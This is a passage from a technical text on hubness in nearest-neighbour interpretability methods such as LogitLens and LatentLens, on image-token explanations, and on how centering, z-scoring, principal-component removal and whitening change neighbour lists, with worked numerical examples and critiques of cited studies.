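The paper's closest test of hubness reduction was scaling the vectors to length 1, with effects ranging from almost no hubs left in OLMo to no reduction in Llama. Even in OLMo, nobody checked whether the new neighbours were more meaningful than the old ones. The first author's earlier work did test hubness reduction, but on Sentence-BERT, a model trained to produce sentence embeddings. The advice to reduce hubness is reasonable for comparisons with large nuisance hubs, but the paper shows only that such hubs occur and gives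 no evidence that reducing them improves the results.

The same treatment could harm next-token predictions, because a method that lowers the rank of "the" everywhere would also lower it where "the" is correct.

### How to judge a hub

Whether a hub is an error depends on what the list is meant to report, so that has to come first. The following checks then help to separate the two cases:

1. **Relation to the query.** Take some queries that return the hub and some that don't, and ask a person who can't see the lists whether the hub's label suits each one. A nuisance hub suits both groups equally well or equally badly.
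2. **Frequency.** Compare the hub's count with how common its label is in the same kind of text as the queries. Junk tokens fail this check immediately. Passing it is only weak evidence, because a model that ignored its input could pass too.
3. **Accuracy.** If there is a known right answer, measure how often the hub is right when it ranks first, and compare that with a fixed guess that ignores the query.

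The first check matters most when there is no right answer to compare with, as when the neighbours are contexts. The OLMo hub that ends in "The" would fail this check if the list is meant to show similar topics, but might pass if it is meant to show similar grammar. When the checks disagree, the hub's relation to the query should take priority, because a label that doesn't depend on the query can't explain the query.

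### Frequent tokens in LogitLens

At the final layer, LogitLens ranks tokens as the model does, so its hubs are prediction hubs. If the text is "The treaty was signed in" and the top token is "the", that result correctly reports the model's prediction. But the activation may also encode that the sentence is about a treaty and that the event is in the past, and the list of tokens need not reflect either.

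The frequency of a label limits how much a reader can learn from it. If a label appears in a share *s* of all lists, seeing it can multiply the probability of any claim about the activation by at most 1/*s*. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the label can't appear in more than 100% of the cases where the claim is true. The limit is 2.6 for a hub in 39% of lists and 1,000 for a label in 0.1% of lists. Deleting "the" from the list would misreport what the model predicts, but "the" is weak evidence about what the activation encodes.

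At earlier layers, a frequent token may not even reflect the model's prediction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* examined Pythia-6.9B with TunedLens, a variant of LogitLens that first applies a trained linear map and adds a trained constant at each layer. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of those common first-layer tokens differed from the model's final prediction.

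The researchers interpret the frequent tokens as statistical guesses that early layers make before they have enough context. To check whether these tokens came from TunedLens's training instead, they retrained it with the weight of "the" cut to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This makes a training bias less likely, but TunedLens adds the same constant to every activation. If an activation carries little usable information, the constant alone might produce "the".

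Plain LogitLens gave nearly the opposite result on the same models. Its top tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most common, probably because it doesn't decode those layers properly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that LogitLens is biased towards some vocabulary items, relative to the model's real output, until the very end of the network. A hub at an early layer can therefore be a product of the lens, and trying a different lens is an easy way to check.

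LogitLens can also have hubs that are clearly not sensible predictions. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to image tokens from 500 photographs. In the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5 7B, some background tokens in a picture gave the meaningless word "kwiet" at layer after layer, while a token showing a phone gave "phone" from about layer 20. The "kwiet" tokens also received a large share of the model's attention, but the score that Chen and colleagues use to find such words includes attention, so this link partly results from how they selected the words.

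"Kwiet" fails all three checks as a description of the picture, but its recurrence may still mark activations of a particular type. Chen and colleagues reduced the attention these tokens received in a version of the model they had already modified to describe images more accurately. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects rose from 18.2% to between 19.0% and 20.2%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the model may make some use of these activations even though LogitLens gives them a meaningless word.

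## A worked case: hubs in explanations of image tokens

When Krojer and colleagues first tested LatentLens on image tokens, it gave weak results for some models. In November 2026 they traced the weakest of these results to a few hubs in the reference pool.

### The pool, the search and the judge

The captions in the pool come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of parts of photographs, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". Krojer and colleagues chose the stored activations at random, up to 20 per vocabulary token at each of eight layers. The captions contain 26,862 different tokens, so the pool could hold up to 4.3 million vectors. It holds about 2.5 million, presumably because many tokens occur fewer than 20 times. The search covers all eight layers at once and returns the five closest vectors.

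A second AI model, GPT-5, judges the results. It receives the picture, with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, and the five words without the captions they came from. An image token counts as interpretable if at least one word fits something in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's judgements matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases.

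This set-up can easily hide a hub. The judge evaluates one list at a time, so it can't detect that the same word recurs across lists. A token counts as interpretable if even one word in its list fits, so a single unrelated hub vector doesn't make it uninterpretable. Unrelated words would have to fill all five places, although one word could fill them all, because the pool may hold up to 160 versions of it.

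A hub with a vague label can even pass the test. In one experiment, the researchers trained the network that connects images to the language model only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The judge still rated about 38% of image tokens as interpretable, based on the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

### Weak results in some models

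The researchers tested 15 models that accept images. They built nine by pairing three vision encoders with three language models and training only the connecting network. The other six were existing models. Across all models and layers, the judge rated an average of 68% of image tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens.

In the nine models they built, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. The existing models varied much more:

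| Model | LatentLens, average over layers | After z-scoring, range over layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% | – |
| Molmo-72B | 78% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% | roughly 50–80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33–35% | roughly 50–80% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% | roughly 50–80% |

The averages for the last three models don't show the sharp drops at some layers. The paper originally didn't explain why larger models had less consistent results across layers, and left that to future work. A reader could reasonably have concluded that image tokens in some large models don't resemble text very much.

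### The hubs behind the drops

The latest version of the paper gives a different explanation. A few stored text activations were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. The researchers removed these hubs by z-scoring image tokens and text activations separately, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They computed these statistics from inputs outside the test. With the same judge and images, the three models with the largest drops then scored roughly 50% to 80% at every layer.

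The hubs had therefore made LatentLens understate how much it could interpret in these models. If the corrected averages for the three models are between 50% and 80%, the average over all 15 models would rise from 68% to between 69% and 76%. The correction hardly changes the overall result, but it nearly reverses the conclusion about the two largest drops.

Krojer and colleagues describe the short update as part of ongoing work. They don't report which vectors were hubs, what labels those vectors had, or how many lists they appeared in. They also don't report results for z-scoring on the models that already did well, so the update doesn't show whether the correction is harmless when there are no large hubs.

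The judged lists were probably enough to reveal the problem. The main test used 100 patches from 100 images, which gave 500 list places per layer to fill from a pool of 2.5 million vectors. If the lists were random, the chance that even one vector appeared twice would be only about 5%. Some repeats are normal because real pictures have objects in common, but sorting the vectors by frequency would reveal any that appeared in dozens of lists.

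### Near-identical image tokens also share neighbours

A label can also recur because the queries are nearly the same. In notes on the history of the project, Krojer and colleagues recall that uninterpretable image tokens often had the same EmbeddingLens neighbours and often came from unremarkable background regions. They wondered whether these tokens had a special function in the model.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found a pattern like this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They grouped the image tokens of each picture by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.9. The largest group held about 30% of the tokens, and its average vector was nearly the same across pictures, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. They call the tokens in this group "dead". The vocabulary entries nearest to these tokens were mostly punctuation and word fragments.

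Two smaller groups of "sink" tokens were also almost identical across pictures. Sink tokens have little content of their own but have unusually long vectors in the vision encoder or receive a lot of attention in the language model. One group's average vector was closest to the embedding of "igh", and the other's to "jav". Dead and sink tokens together made up about 40% of the total. Fan and colleagues call the rest "alive" because they carry information about the particular picture.

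Many of the queries are near copies of one another and have the same neighbours, so the embedding of "igh" can have a high k-occurrence without being central in the vocabulary. Correcting the pool wouldn't give these queries more informative labels, because they may contain no information specific to the picture.

We can tell the two situations apart by collecting all the queries that return a hub, subtracting the mean of all queries from each, and calculating the average cosine between them. A value near 1 means the queries are near copies. A low value means quite different queries return the same vector, which points to a fault in the comparison. Without this subtraction, a shift common to all queries could make any set of them look like copies.

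Near copies probably don't explain the drops in LatentLens. Z-scoring applies the same change to every image token, so nearly identical tokens should mostly stay that way and keep the same neighbours. The pattern across models doesn't fit either. According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Qwen2.5-VL has no large repeated group, but its 32-billion-parameter version had one of the largest drops in LatentLens. LLaVA-1.5 has such a group but was not among the three worst cases. This comparison is rough, because Fan and colleagues looked for the groups only at the language model's input, and the LatentLens drops may occur at later layers.

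Near copies may still limit the score. About 60% of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B are alive, and LatentLens scored between 55% and 62% on that model. The two figures could match by coincidence, since neither paper checks whether the alive tokens are the ones LatentLens can interpret.

Sorting tokens by a repeated label is also unreliable. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that labelling every token by its nearest word put many sink tokens in the alive group. The average vector of a group may be closest to "jav" even when many of its members are closest to other words.

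A meaningless label also doesn't prove that the token can be removed without harm. When Fan and colleagues deleted the dead tokens, the average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. But Kim and colleagues tested three methods that delete half of all image tokens to save computation, and protecting the dead tokens improved the results of one method by 0.93% on average and made almost no difference to the other two.

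### Which part of z-scoring helped

Z-scoring changes the mean and scale of every coordinate, for both image tokens and text. The update reports only the combined effect, so it doesn't show which of these changes removed the hubs.

A common shift is one possible cause. In this invented example, all image tokens share a mean of (10, 0, 0), and the other two coordinates carry the content. A clock patch is (10, 2, 0) and a grass patch is (10, 0, 2). The pool holds "clocks" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grass" at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "photo" at (1, 0, 0), all of length 1.

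| Stored vector | Cosine with clock patch | Cosine with grass patch | Clock patch minus image mean | Grass patch minus image mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "clocks" | 0.75 | 0.59 | **0.80** | 0 |
| "grass" | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0 | **0.80** |
| "photo" | **0.98** | **0.98** | 0 | 0 |

"Photo" is the nearest neighbour of both patches because it points in the direction that all image tokens share. Subtracting the image mean from the patches fixes this without changing the pool or rescaling anything. Subtracting a single mean calculated over images and text together could have left both off-centre, which is a good reason to use a separate mean for each.

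Kim and colleagues accidentally produced a similar effect when they added three vectors to LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary embeddings: the average dead token and the averages of the two sink groups. They wanted each image token to match either one of these averages or a word. Instead, alive tokens matched the average dead token, apparently because image tokens are more similar to each other than to words with related meanings. A pool of text activations could have the same problem if a few of them happen to lie on the image tokens' side of the space.

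There is also some evidence of a shared offset in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a smaller relative of one of the affected models. *Centering before Pruning* (2026) subtracts the mean of the model's image tokens to remove what they have in common, then uses the differences between them to decide which ones to delete.

An outlier dimension is another possible cause. The researchers looked for outlier dimensions and found no systematic evidence of them, but their check was unlikely to reveal this problem. For each of the nine models they had built, they plotted the coordinate values of the longest image token, which were roughly normally distributed with no extreme outliers. This check didn't cover the six existing models, where the largest drops occurred, or the text activations, which include the hubs. It also can't detect a common shift spread over many coordinates. If every image token were the same normally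 distributed vector plus a small deviation, each plot would look normal even though all the tokens pointed in nearly the same direction.

Hub counts would help decide between these causes. Reversing the sign of a query reverses the order of its cosines, so the vector that ranked first ranks last. If image tokens were spread symmetrically around the origin, no vector could be the nearest neighbour of more than half of them. A vector that comes first in 80% of lists, for example, would show that the image tokens are off-centre, which makes their mean the likely cause. If two vectors each come first in 40% of lists, the cause could instead be a coordinate that is large and positive for some tokens and large and negative for others. Subtracting the mean wouldn't fix that, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation might.

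Shrinking the pool would be another useful test. In three of the models the researchers built, a random 1% of the captions' activations gave an average score of 67%, compared with 72% for the full pool. In the affected models, a 1% sample would leave out most of the hubs. If the score then rose sharply, the hubs were probably a few odd vectors. If it stayed low, other vectors would have become hubs instead, as expected if the image tokens share an offset.

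### Other results that use the same lists

The hubs could also affect the paper's findings about layers. Krojer and colleagues report a "Mid-Layer Leap", in which image tokens at the language model's input are most similar to text activations from its middle layers. With one pairing of models, the closest text activations always came from layer 16, whichever layer the image token came from. They interpret the leap as a sign that image tokens already resemble partly processed text when they enter the language model.

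But if the text activations from one layer lie closer to the average image token, that layer would supply most of the neighbours regardless of content. The researchers found the same leap in all six existing models, including the three with large hubs, and the update doesn't recalculate it. The leap may well be real, since it also appears in models without large drops, but it needs checking with z-scored vectors.

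The update corrected only LatentLens, so the comparison between lenses is also no longer like for like. EmbeddingLens may have hubs too. Nielsen and colleagues found almost no vocabulary hubs in OLMo after scaling but many in Llama, and EmbeddingLens did better on OLMo (34–62% of image tokens interpretable) than on Llama (20–50%). This is consistent with hubs lowering its score, but it covers only two models, and the hubs they found were among unembedding vectors.

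*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) separately replicated LatentLens on four models, with up to 30 stored activations per token, and found signs of the same fault. A small fraction of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces with high cosine similarity, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers therefore retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that weren't blank. This filter would still let through a hub labelled with an ordinary word. The researchers also report that their own method scores at least as well as LatentLens on every model. The gap might be smaller if LatentLens had used z-scored vectors, at least in any model with hubs like those Krojer and colleagues found.

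A hub's label ranks about equally high inside and outside an object, so comparing the two regions of a picture can expose the hub. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies a version of LogitLens to image tokens and separates the tokens inside an object's bounding box from those outside it.

A trained probe, a small model that predicts a label from an activation, is another useful comparison because it doesn't search for neighbours. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses one alongside LatentLens and LogitLens to look for words in speech tokens. If a probe can still identify the content at a layer where the neighbour lists fail, the information is present and the problem is probably in the neighbour search.

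## Correcting the coordinates: centering, z-scoring, component removal and whitening

Four common corrections change the vectors before the neighbour search. Centering moves the origin, z-scoring also rescales each coordinate, component removal deletes a few directions, and whitening rescales every direction. Using any of them assumes that some property of the vectors is irrelevant to the explanation. If that property is relevant, the correction can make the neighbour lists worse.

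### Centering

Centering subtracts a mean vector μ from each activation:

*x* → *x* − μ

Centering removes a common shift. It changes dot products and cosines, but leaves Euclidean distances unchanged if we subtract the same mean from queries and pool vectors.

Suppose the mean activation is (10, 0, 0). The query is (10, 2, 0), and the pool contains A = (10, 4, 0) and B = (10, 0.5, 1).

| Pool vector | Raw cosine | Cosine after centering | Euclidean distance |
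| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9833 | **1.00** | 2.00 |
| B | **0.9843** | 0.45 | **1.80** |

Raw cosine ranks B higher because, as derived earlier for a large common shift, it orders pool vectors roughly by the distance between their deviations from the mean and the query's. Centered cosine ranks A higher because A deviates from the mean in the same direction as the query.

A is the better answer if a deviation's direction represents the content and its length represents how strongly that content is present. If the second coordinate stands for "clock" and the third for "tower", the query and A are both about clocks, while B is mostly about a tower. But if the second coordinate encodes a quantity, such as a year or a size, distance is the better measure, because 2 and 4 are different values and cosine doesn't distinguish them.

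Centered cosine also gives short deviations as much weight as long ones. If random variation changes each coordinate by about 1, the direction of B's deviation, (0.5, 1), could be entirely random. Pool vectors close to the mean can then match queries by chance.

### Why centering reduces hubs

Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, explain the effect for dot products. Take two pool vectors *h* and *l* and a random query *q*. The difference between their scores is

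*h*·*q* − *l*·*q* = (*h* − *l*)·*q*

Averaged over all queries, the difference between the scores of *h* and *l* is (*h* − *l*)·μ, where μ is the mean query. If *h* has the larger dot product with μ, it scores higher than *l* on average. After centering, the difference for a query *q* is (*h* − *l*)·(*q* − μ), which averages to zero, so neither vector scores higher on average.

Pool vectors with equal average scores can still have unequal chances of entering a neighbour list, because only the highest scores enter and a longer vector's scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores are roughly normal and a typical pool vector enters 0.1% of lists. A vector whose deviation from the mean is twice as long would enter about 6%. Suzuki and colleagues avoided most of this problem by scaling all vectors to length 1 before centering them. A pool of raw activations with very different lengths would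 need the same scaling, or cosine in place of the dot product.

In one experiment, a program chose the sense of an ambiguous word by a vote among the most similar labelled sentences. Centering reduced the average k-skewness from 4.55 to 1.19 and raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 60.3 to 64.0. It also improved results on two document classification tasks by 4.5 and 2.5 points.

Centering also helped with clustered data. Suzuki and colleagues generated ten clusters of 100 vectors each, and centering raised the share of neighbours in the correct cluster from 22.7% to 31.6%. More than two-thirds of the neighbours were still in the wrong cluster, even though centering had removed the largest hubs.

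Centering *h* in LogitLens, by subtracting the mean activation, would lower each token's logit by that token's average logit, if we ignore the final rescaling step. "The" would drop down most lists because its average logit is high. The new lists might better describe what is unusual about an activation, but they would no longer show the model's prediction.

### What centering does to recent models

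In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested centering on activations from eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns, they predicted the cosine between a model's activations from five other similarity measures, including older word embeddings, the average of the other seven models, and the model's own answers in word-association tasks. They measured the fit with R², the share of variance in the cosines that the prediction explains.

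| | Raw activations | Centered activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² in the best layer | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| R² averaged over layers | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Centering hardly improved the best layer but helped more on average, so it must have improved some of the other layers more. Someone who has already chosen a layer with good neighbours may gain little from centering.

This is only indirect evidence about explanations. A higher R² means the cosines agree better with other measures of similarity, which could happen even if the top five neighbours stayed the same. Centering also changed the cosines being predicted and probably the average of the other models, so the two R² values aren't strictly comparable.

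### When the mean is the wrong centre

Centering removes hubs that are similar to the overall mean, but not hubs that are similar only to the vectors around them. For the simulated documents described earlier, Hara and colleagues found in 2015 that centering cut the skewness from 4.45 to 0.27 in the set of 2,000, but only from 5.88 to 5.82 in the set of 10,000.

Their remedy, localized centering, subtracts a different amount for each pool vector *r*:

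score(*q*, *r*) = *q*·*r* − *r*·*c*(*r*)

Here *c*(*r*) is the mean of the pool vectors closest to *r*, for example the closest 20. The second term is the average similarity between *r* and its own neighbours, so a vector in a crowded region must be more similar to the query to enter a list. If *c*(*r*) were the mean of the whole pool, the ranking would be the same as with ordinary centering. On the 10,000 simulated documents, localized centering reduced the skewness to 0.33.

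Hara and colleagues then used the method to classify real documents by their ten nearest neighbours:

| Collection | Skewness: raw, centered, localized | Accuracy: raw, centered, localized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebKB | 2.64, 2.85, 1.13 | 75.3%, 75.6%, 76.1% |
| Reuters-52 | 14.82, 11.04, 1.76 | 87.2%, 88.5%, 90.1% |
| TDT2-30 | 3.63, 3.18, 0.91 | 96.4%, 96.3%, 96.4% |
| 20Newsgroups | 3.25, 2.99, 0.81 | 85.9%, 86.0%, 87.7% |

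Part of the fall in skewness is to be expected, because the researchers used skewness to tune the method's settings. Accuracy is a fairer test, and it rose by 2.9 points on Reuters-52 but did not rise on TDT2-30, even though skewness there fell by three quarters, so a large fall in hubness doesn't guarantee better neighbours.

One can decide between the two versions by correlating each pool vector's k-occurrence with its similarity to the mean query, and then with its average similarity to its own neighbours. If only the second correlation is high, ordinary centering is unlikely to help much.

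Localized centering can rank an unrelated vector above a relevant one when the pool contains near-duplicates, as a LatentLens pool may. Suppose 20 stored versions of "clocks" have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other, and a clock query has a cosine of 0.80 with one of them. That version scores 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. An unrelated vector in a sparse region might have a cosine of 0.20 with the query and an average of 0.30 with its own neighbours, so it ranks higher with a score of 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Merging near-duplicates before calculating the local means would avoid this.

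### Z-scoring

Z-scoring subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Z-scoring removes a common shift and stops a high-variance coordinate from dominating the comparison. In the earlier example of an outlier dimension, the query was (2, 1, 20), "clock" was (2, 1, 5) and "and" was (−2, −1, 20). Suppose the coordinates have means of 0, 0 and 12 and standard deviations of 2, 1 and 8.

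| Correction | Cosine with "clock" | Cosine with "and" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centering | −0.84 | **0.86** |
| Z-scoring | **0.39** | −0.33 |

Centering alone leaves "and" in first place because the third coordinate still varies far more than the others. Z-scoring puts "clock" first because it gives every coordinate the same variance. When the third coordinate may carry some content, rescaling it this way is safer than deleting it.

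Z-scoring evens out variance only along individual coordinates, so it does not correct a dominant direction that mixes several of them. For example, suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The variance is 1.98 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.02 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Z-scoring leaves this ratio of 99 to 1 unchanged, because each coordinate already has a standard deviation of 1.

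Z-scoring can also inflate coordinates that hardly vary. If a coordinate changes only because of rounding error, dividing by its tiny standard deviation gives the rounding error as much weight as any other coordinate.

The best evidence for z-scoring in nearest-neighbour explanations is the LatentLens result for image tokens, but that test didn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of centering.

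### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed deleting the first few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. If *c* = *x* − μ is a centered vector and *u*₁, …, *u*_D are the top *D* directions, each of length 1, the corrected vector is

*x*′ = *c* − (*u*₁·*c*)*u*₁ − … − (*u*_D·*c*)*u*_D

The printed algorithm calculates the projections from the original vector *x* instead of the centered vector *c*. This small flaw gives all the vectors a new common shift whenever the mean is not perpendicular to the deleted directions. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applies the procedure to activations from language models, prints the same version. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) uses the centered vector, as above.

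Mu and Viswanath studied Word2Vec and a similar method, GloVe, and found that the top two components largely encoded word frequency. The justification for removing them is that frequency has little to do with meaning, so comparisons between vectors should reflect meaning better without it. Removing three components from Word2Vec and two from GloVe improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was from 46.4 to 52.0, for GloVe on a set of rare words. The exception was GloVe on a set of 65 word pairs, where the score fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

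One rule of thumb is to delete about one direction for every 100 dimensions, which would mean about 41 directions for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. The evidence for this rule comes from word vectors, mostly with 300 dimensions, so it only weakly supports deleting that many directions from an activation.

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, regardless of what they mean. Suppose a pool contains medical and legal texts, and the first component separates them. A medical query is (5, 1), a medical pool vector is (5, −0.2) and a legal one is (−5, 1).

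| Pool vector | Cosine before removal | Cosine after removing the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | **0.97** | −1 |
| Legal | −0.92 | **1** |

The removal reverses the ranking because it deletes the most important part of the content. Before removing a component, a researcher should check what it represents by reading the labels of the pool vectors at its two extremes. Removing it may be reasonable for a list meant to show topics if one end has frequent words and the other has rare ones, but the component should stay if its ends are medicine and law.

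### Whitening

Whitening gives all directions equal variance and removes the correlations between them. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, with principal directions *u*₁, *u*₂, … and variances λ₁, λ₂, … along them. Whitening takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean.
2. Measure the result along each principal direction, which gives the numbers *u*ᵢ·(*x* − μ). These are uncorrelated and have variances λᵢ.
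3. Divide each number by √λᵢ, so that every variance becomes 1.

This version is often called PCA whitening. A second version, ZCA whitening, then rotates the vectors back to the original axes, which gives

*z* = Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ)

A rotation doesn't change angles or distances, so the two versions produce identical neighbour lists. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, chose ZCA because it changes the original vectors as little as possible, but this choice didn't affect the cosines they measured.

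The squared distance between two whitened vectors is

|*z* − *z*′|² = (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*′)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the difference along each principal direction in standard deviations. A difference of 5 counts as half a unit where the standard deviation is 10, and as 50 units where it is 0.1. The dot product of two whitened vectors is (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x*′ − μ), and dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the whitened cosine.

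Whitening can make hubs worse if the search then uses Euclidean distance. It gives every direction equal variance, which usually raises the intrinsic dimension, and high intrinsic dimension is associated with strong hubs. The 300-dimensional normally distributed data in the earlier calculation were already white, and they have severe hubs under Euclidean distance but none under cosine. Cosine is therefore the safer choice after whitening, although real activations are not normally distributed and may still have hubs under it.

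### How whitening amplifies noise

Suppose one direction carries content and has a standard deviation of 10, while another carries only noise and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening gives both a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the query is (10, 0.1) and the pool contains two vectors, A = (10, −0.1) with the same content as the query and B = (−5, 0.2) with opposite content.

| Correction | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
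| --- | --- | --- |
| None | **1.00** | −1.00 |
| Whitening | 0.00 | **0.51** |
| Whitening with a ridge of 1 | **0.98** | −0.89 |

Full whitening ranks B first because B's noise happens to have the same sign as the query's. In a space with 50 content directions and 950 noise directions, noise would make up 95% of the average squared length of a whitened vector.

The last row shows a common safeguard, the ridge, which is a small constant ε added to every variance before dividing, so the divisor becomes √(λᵢ + ε). Whitening is nearly full when ε is much smaller than all the variances. If ε is much larger than all of them, every direction is divided by nearly the same number, and the cosines are nearly the same as after centering alone. The right size depends on the variances, so a ridge of 0.001 can be negligible in one layer and dominant in another.

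A direction with small variance may be noise, or it may reflect a rare but important distinction that most activations don't show. Whitening may make such a distinction easier to find, but it doesn't distinguish it from noise.

### Too few activations to estimate the covariance

Whitening an activation with 2,048 coordinates requires a variance for each of 2,048 directions. A sample of *n* activations varies around its mean along at most *n* − 1 directions, so a small sample gives no information about the variance along the rest.

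Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, encountered this problem when they studied why training a model on reasoning problems can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They used whitened cosine to compare the directions in activation space associated with correct reasoning and with refusal. They estimated the covariance at each layer from 600 activations, fewer than the number of coordinates per activation in either of their two models (2,048 and 3,584), and added a ridge of 0.001.

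The sample can therefore determine at most 599 directions. The remaining 1,449 directions in the smaller model, and 2,985 in the larger one, have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The whitened cosine divides by the variance plus the ridge, so each of these directions gets the highest possible weight, 1/0.001 = 1,000. If the other directions each had an estimated variance of 0.1, their weights would be about 10, and a vector with only 1% of its squared length in the zero-variance directions would get about half its whitened squared length from them.

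Zhu and colleagues report that the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, after adding the ridge, stays below 400,000. They conclude that the calculation is numerically stable, meaning that the computer can carry out the division accurately. However, 600 activations may still be too few to estimate the variances.

The choice of sample is another problem. Half of the 600 prompts were harmful and half were ordinary, so the difference between the two groups is probably one of the largest sources of variance. Whitening shrinks such directions, and this one may be closely related to refusal. The reported whitened cosine between the two directions was negative in the middle and later layers, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. That result may be correct, but it needs repeating with more activations and several ridge sizes.

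Whitening needs many more activations than coordinates. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 2,048 directions. With 4,000 independent activations, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.08 to 2.9, so whitening would rescale the directions by very different amounts even though their true variances are equal. With 100 activations per coordinate, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so a real sample should be even larger and come from many texts.

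Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 vectors for models with at most 768 coordinates, which is enough by this standard. With only a small sample, centering and z-scoring are safer because they require estimating one or two numbers per coordinate instead of a full covariance matrix.

### Does whitening improve similarity?

Whitening first became popular for comparing sentences. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, averaged a model's activations over each sentence and compared the cosines with human ratings of similarity. Whitening raised BERT's average rank correlation over seven datasets from 0.630 to 0.678. It barely helped LaBSE (0.716 to 0.717), which was already trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. On SICK, one of the seven datasets, whitening lowered the correlation for all four models tested, so the improvement that the paper calls consistent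 is consistent only in the averages.

Ono and colleagues ran similar tests on both words and sentences:

| Model | Word similarity: raw, whitened | Sentence similarity: raw, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.263, **0.620** | 0.428, **0.596** |
| BERT | 0.560, **0.658** | **0.633**, 0.578 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.718, 0.734 | **0.840**, 0.786 |

The gains were largest for GPT-2, whose activations had an average cosine of 0.997 before whitening. SimCSE-BERT, which is trained to spread sentences apart, did not improve significantly on words and lost accuracy on sentences. These results compare raw vectors with fully whitened ones, so centering alone might account for much of the improvement in GPT-2.

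On the same sentence benchmark, whitening raised BERT's correlation from 0.591 to 0.687 in Huang and colleagues' tests but lowered it from 0.633 to 0.578 in Ono and colleagues' tests. This may be because Huang and colleagues computed the mean and covariance from the sentences they were comparing, while Ono and colleagues computed them from Wikipedia. They also used different layers and slightly different versions of BERT, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the opposite results.

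Ono and colleagues mainly wanted to correct a test for social bias in word embeddings. The test measures, for instance, whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases, with 12 associations disappearing and 10 appearing. Whitening can therefore uncover a real association or erase one. For GPT-2, the instruments test changed from a large effect in the wrong direction (−0.87) to a large one in the expected direction (1.05). But for a contrastive version of RoBERTa, the expected effect fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

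None of these tests counted hubs or checked whether neighbour labels described an activation correctly. The results suggest that whitening is worth trying on a very anisotropic layer with plenty of data, but they give little reason to use it on vectors from a model trained for similarity comparisons.

### Which activations should supply the statistics?

The mean and covariance should come from a broad, representative sample of the inputs the explanations will cover. If every query in the sample is a photograph of a kitchen, the mean query contains whatever the model uses to represent kitchens. Subtracting the mean removes that content, so "kitchen" may disappear from the lists even though it describes every picture.

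The statistics should also stay fixed while the method is in use. If a program recalculates the mean for each batch of queries, the explanation of an activation depends on the other activations in the batch. In tests of accuracy, the statistics should come from data outside the test set. Schiekiera and colleagues, for example, calculated their means from the words used to fit the prediction and applied them unchanged to the test words.

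**Two kinds of input.** Queries and pool vectors can have different means, as image tokens and text activations do. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) makes a similar point about search engines, where short queries and long documents have distinct characteristics. Let *a* be the vector subtracted from each pool vector *r*, and *b* the vector subtracted from the query *q*. The dot product is

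(*r* − *a*)·(*q* − *b*) = *r*·(*q* − *b*) − *a*·(*q* − *b*)

The last term is the same for every pool vector, so with dot products only the mean of the queries affects the ranking, and *a* does not. With cosine, *a* matters too, because it changes the length of each centered pool vector. Separate means are then a sensible default, provided both samples cover a similar range of subjects. For the same reason, a pool that mixes several layers may need a separate mean for each layer.

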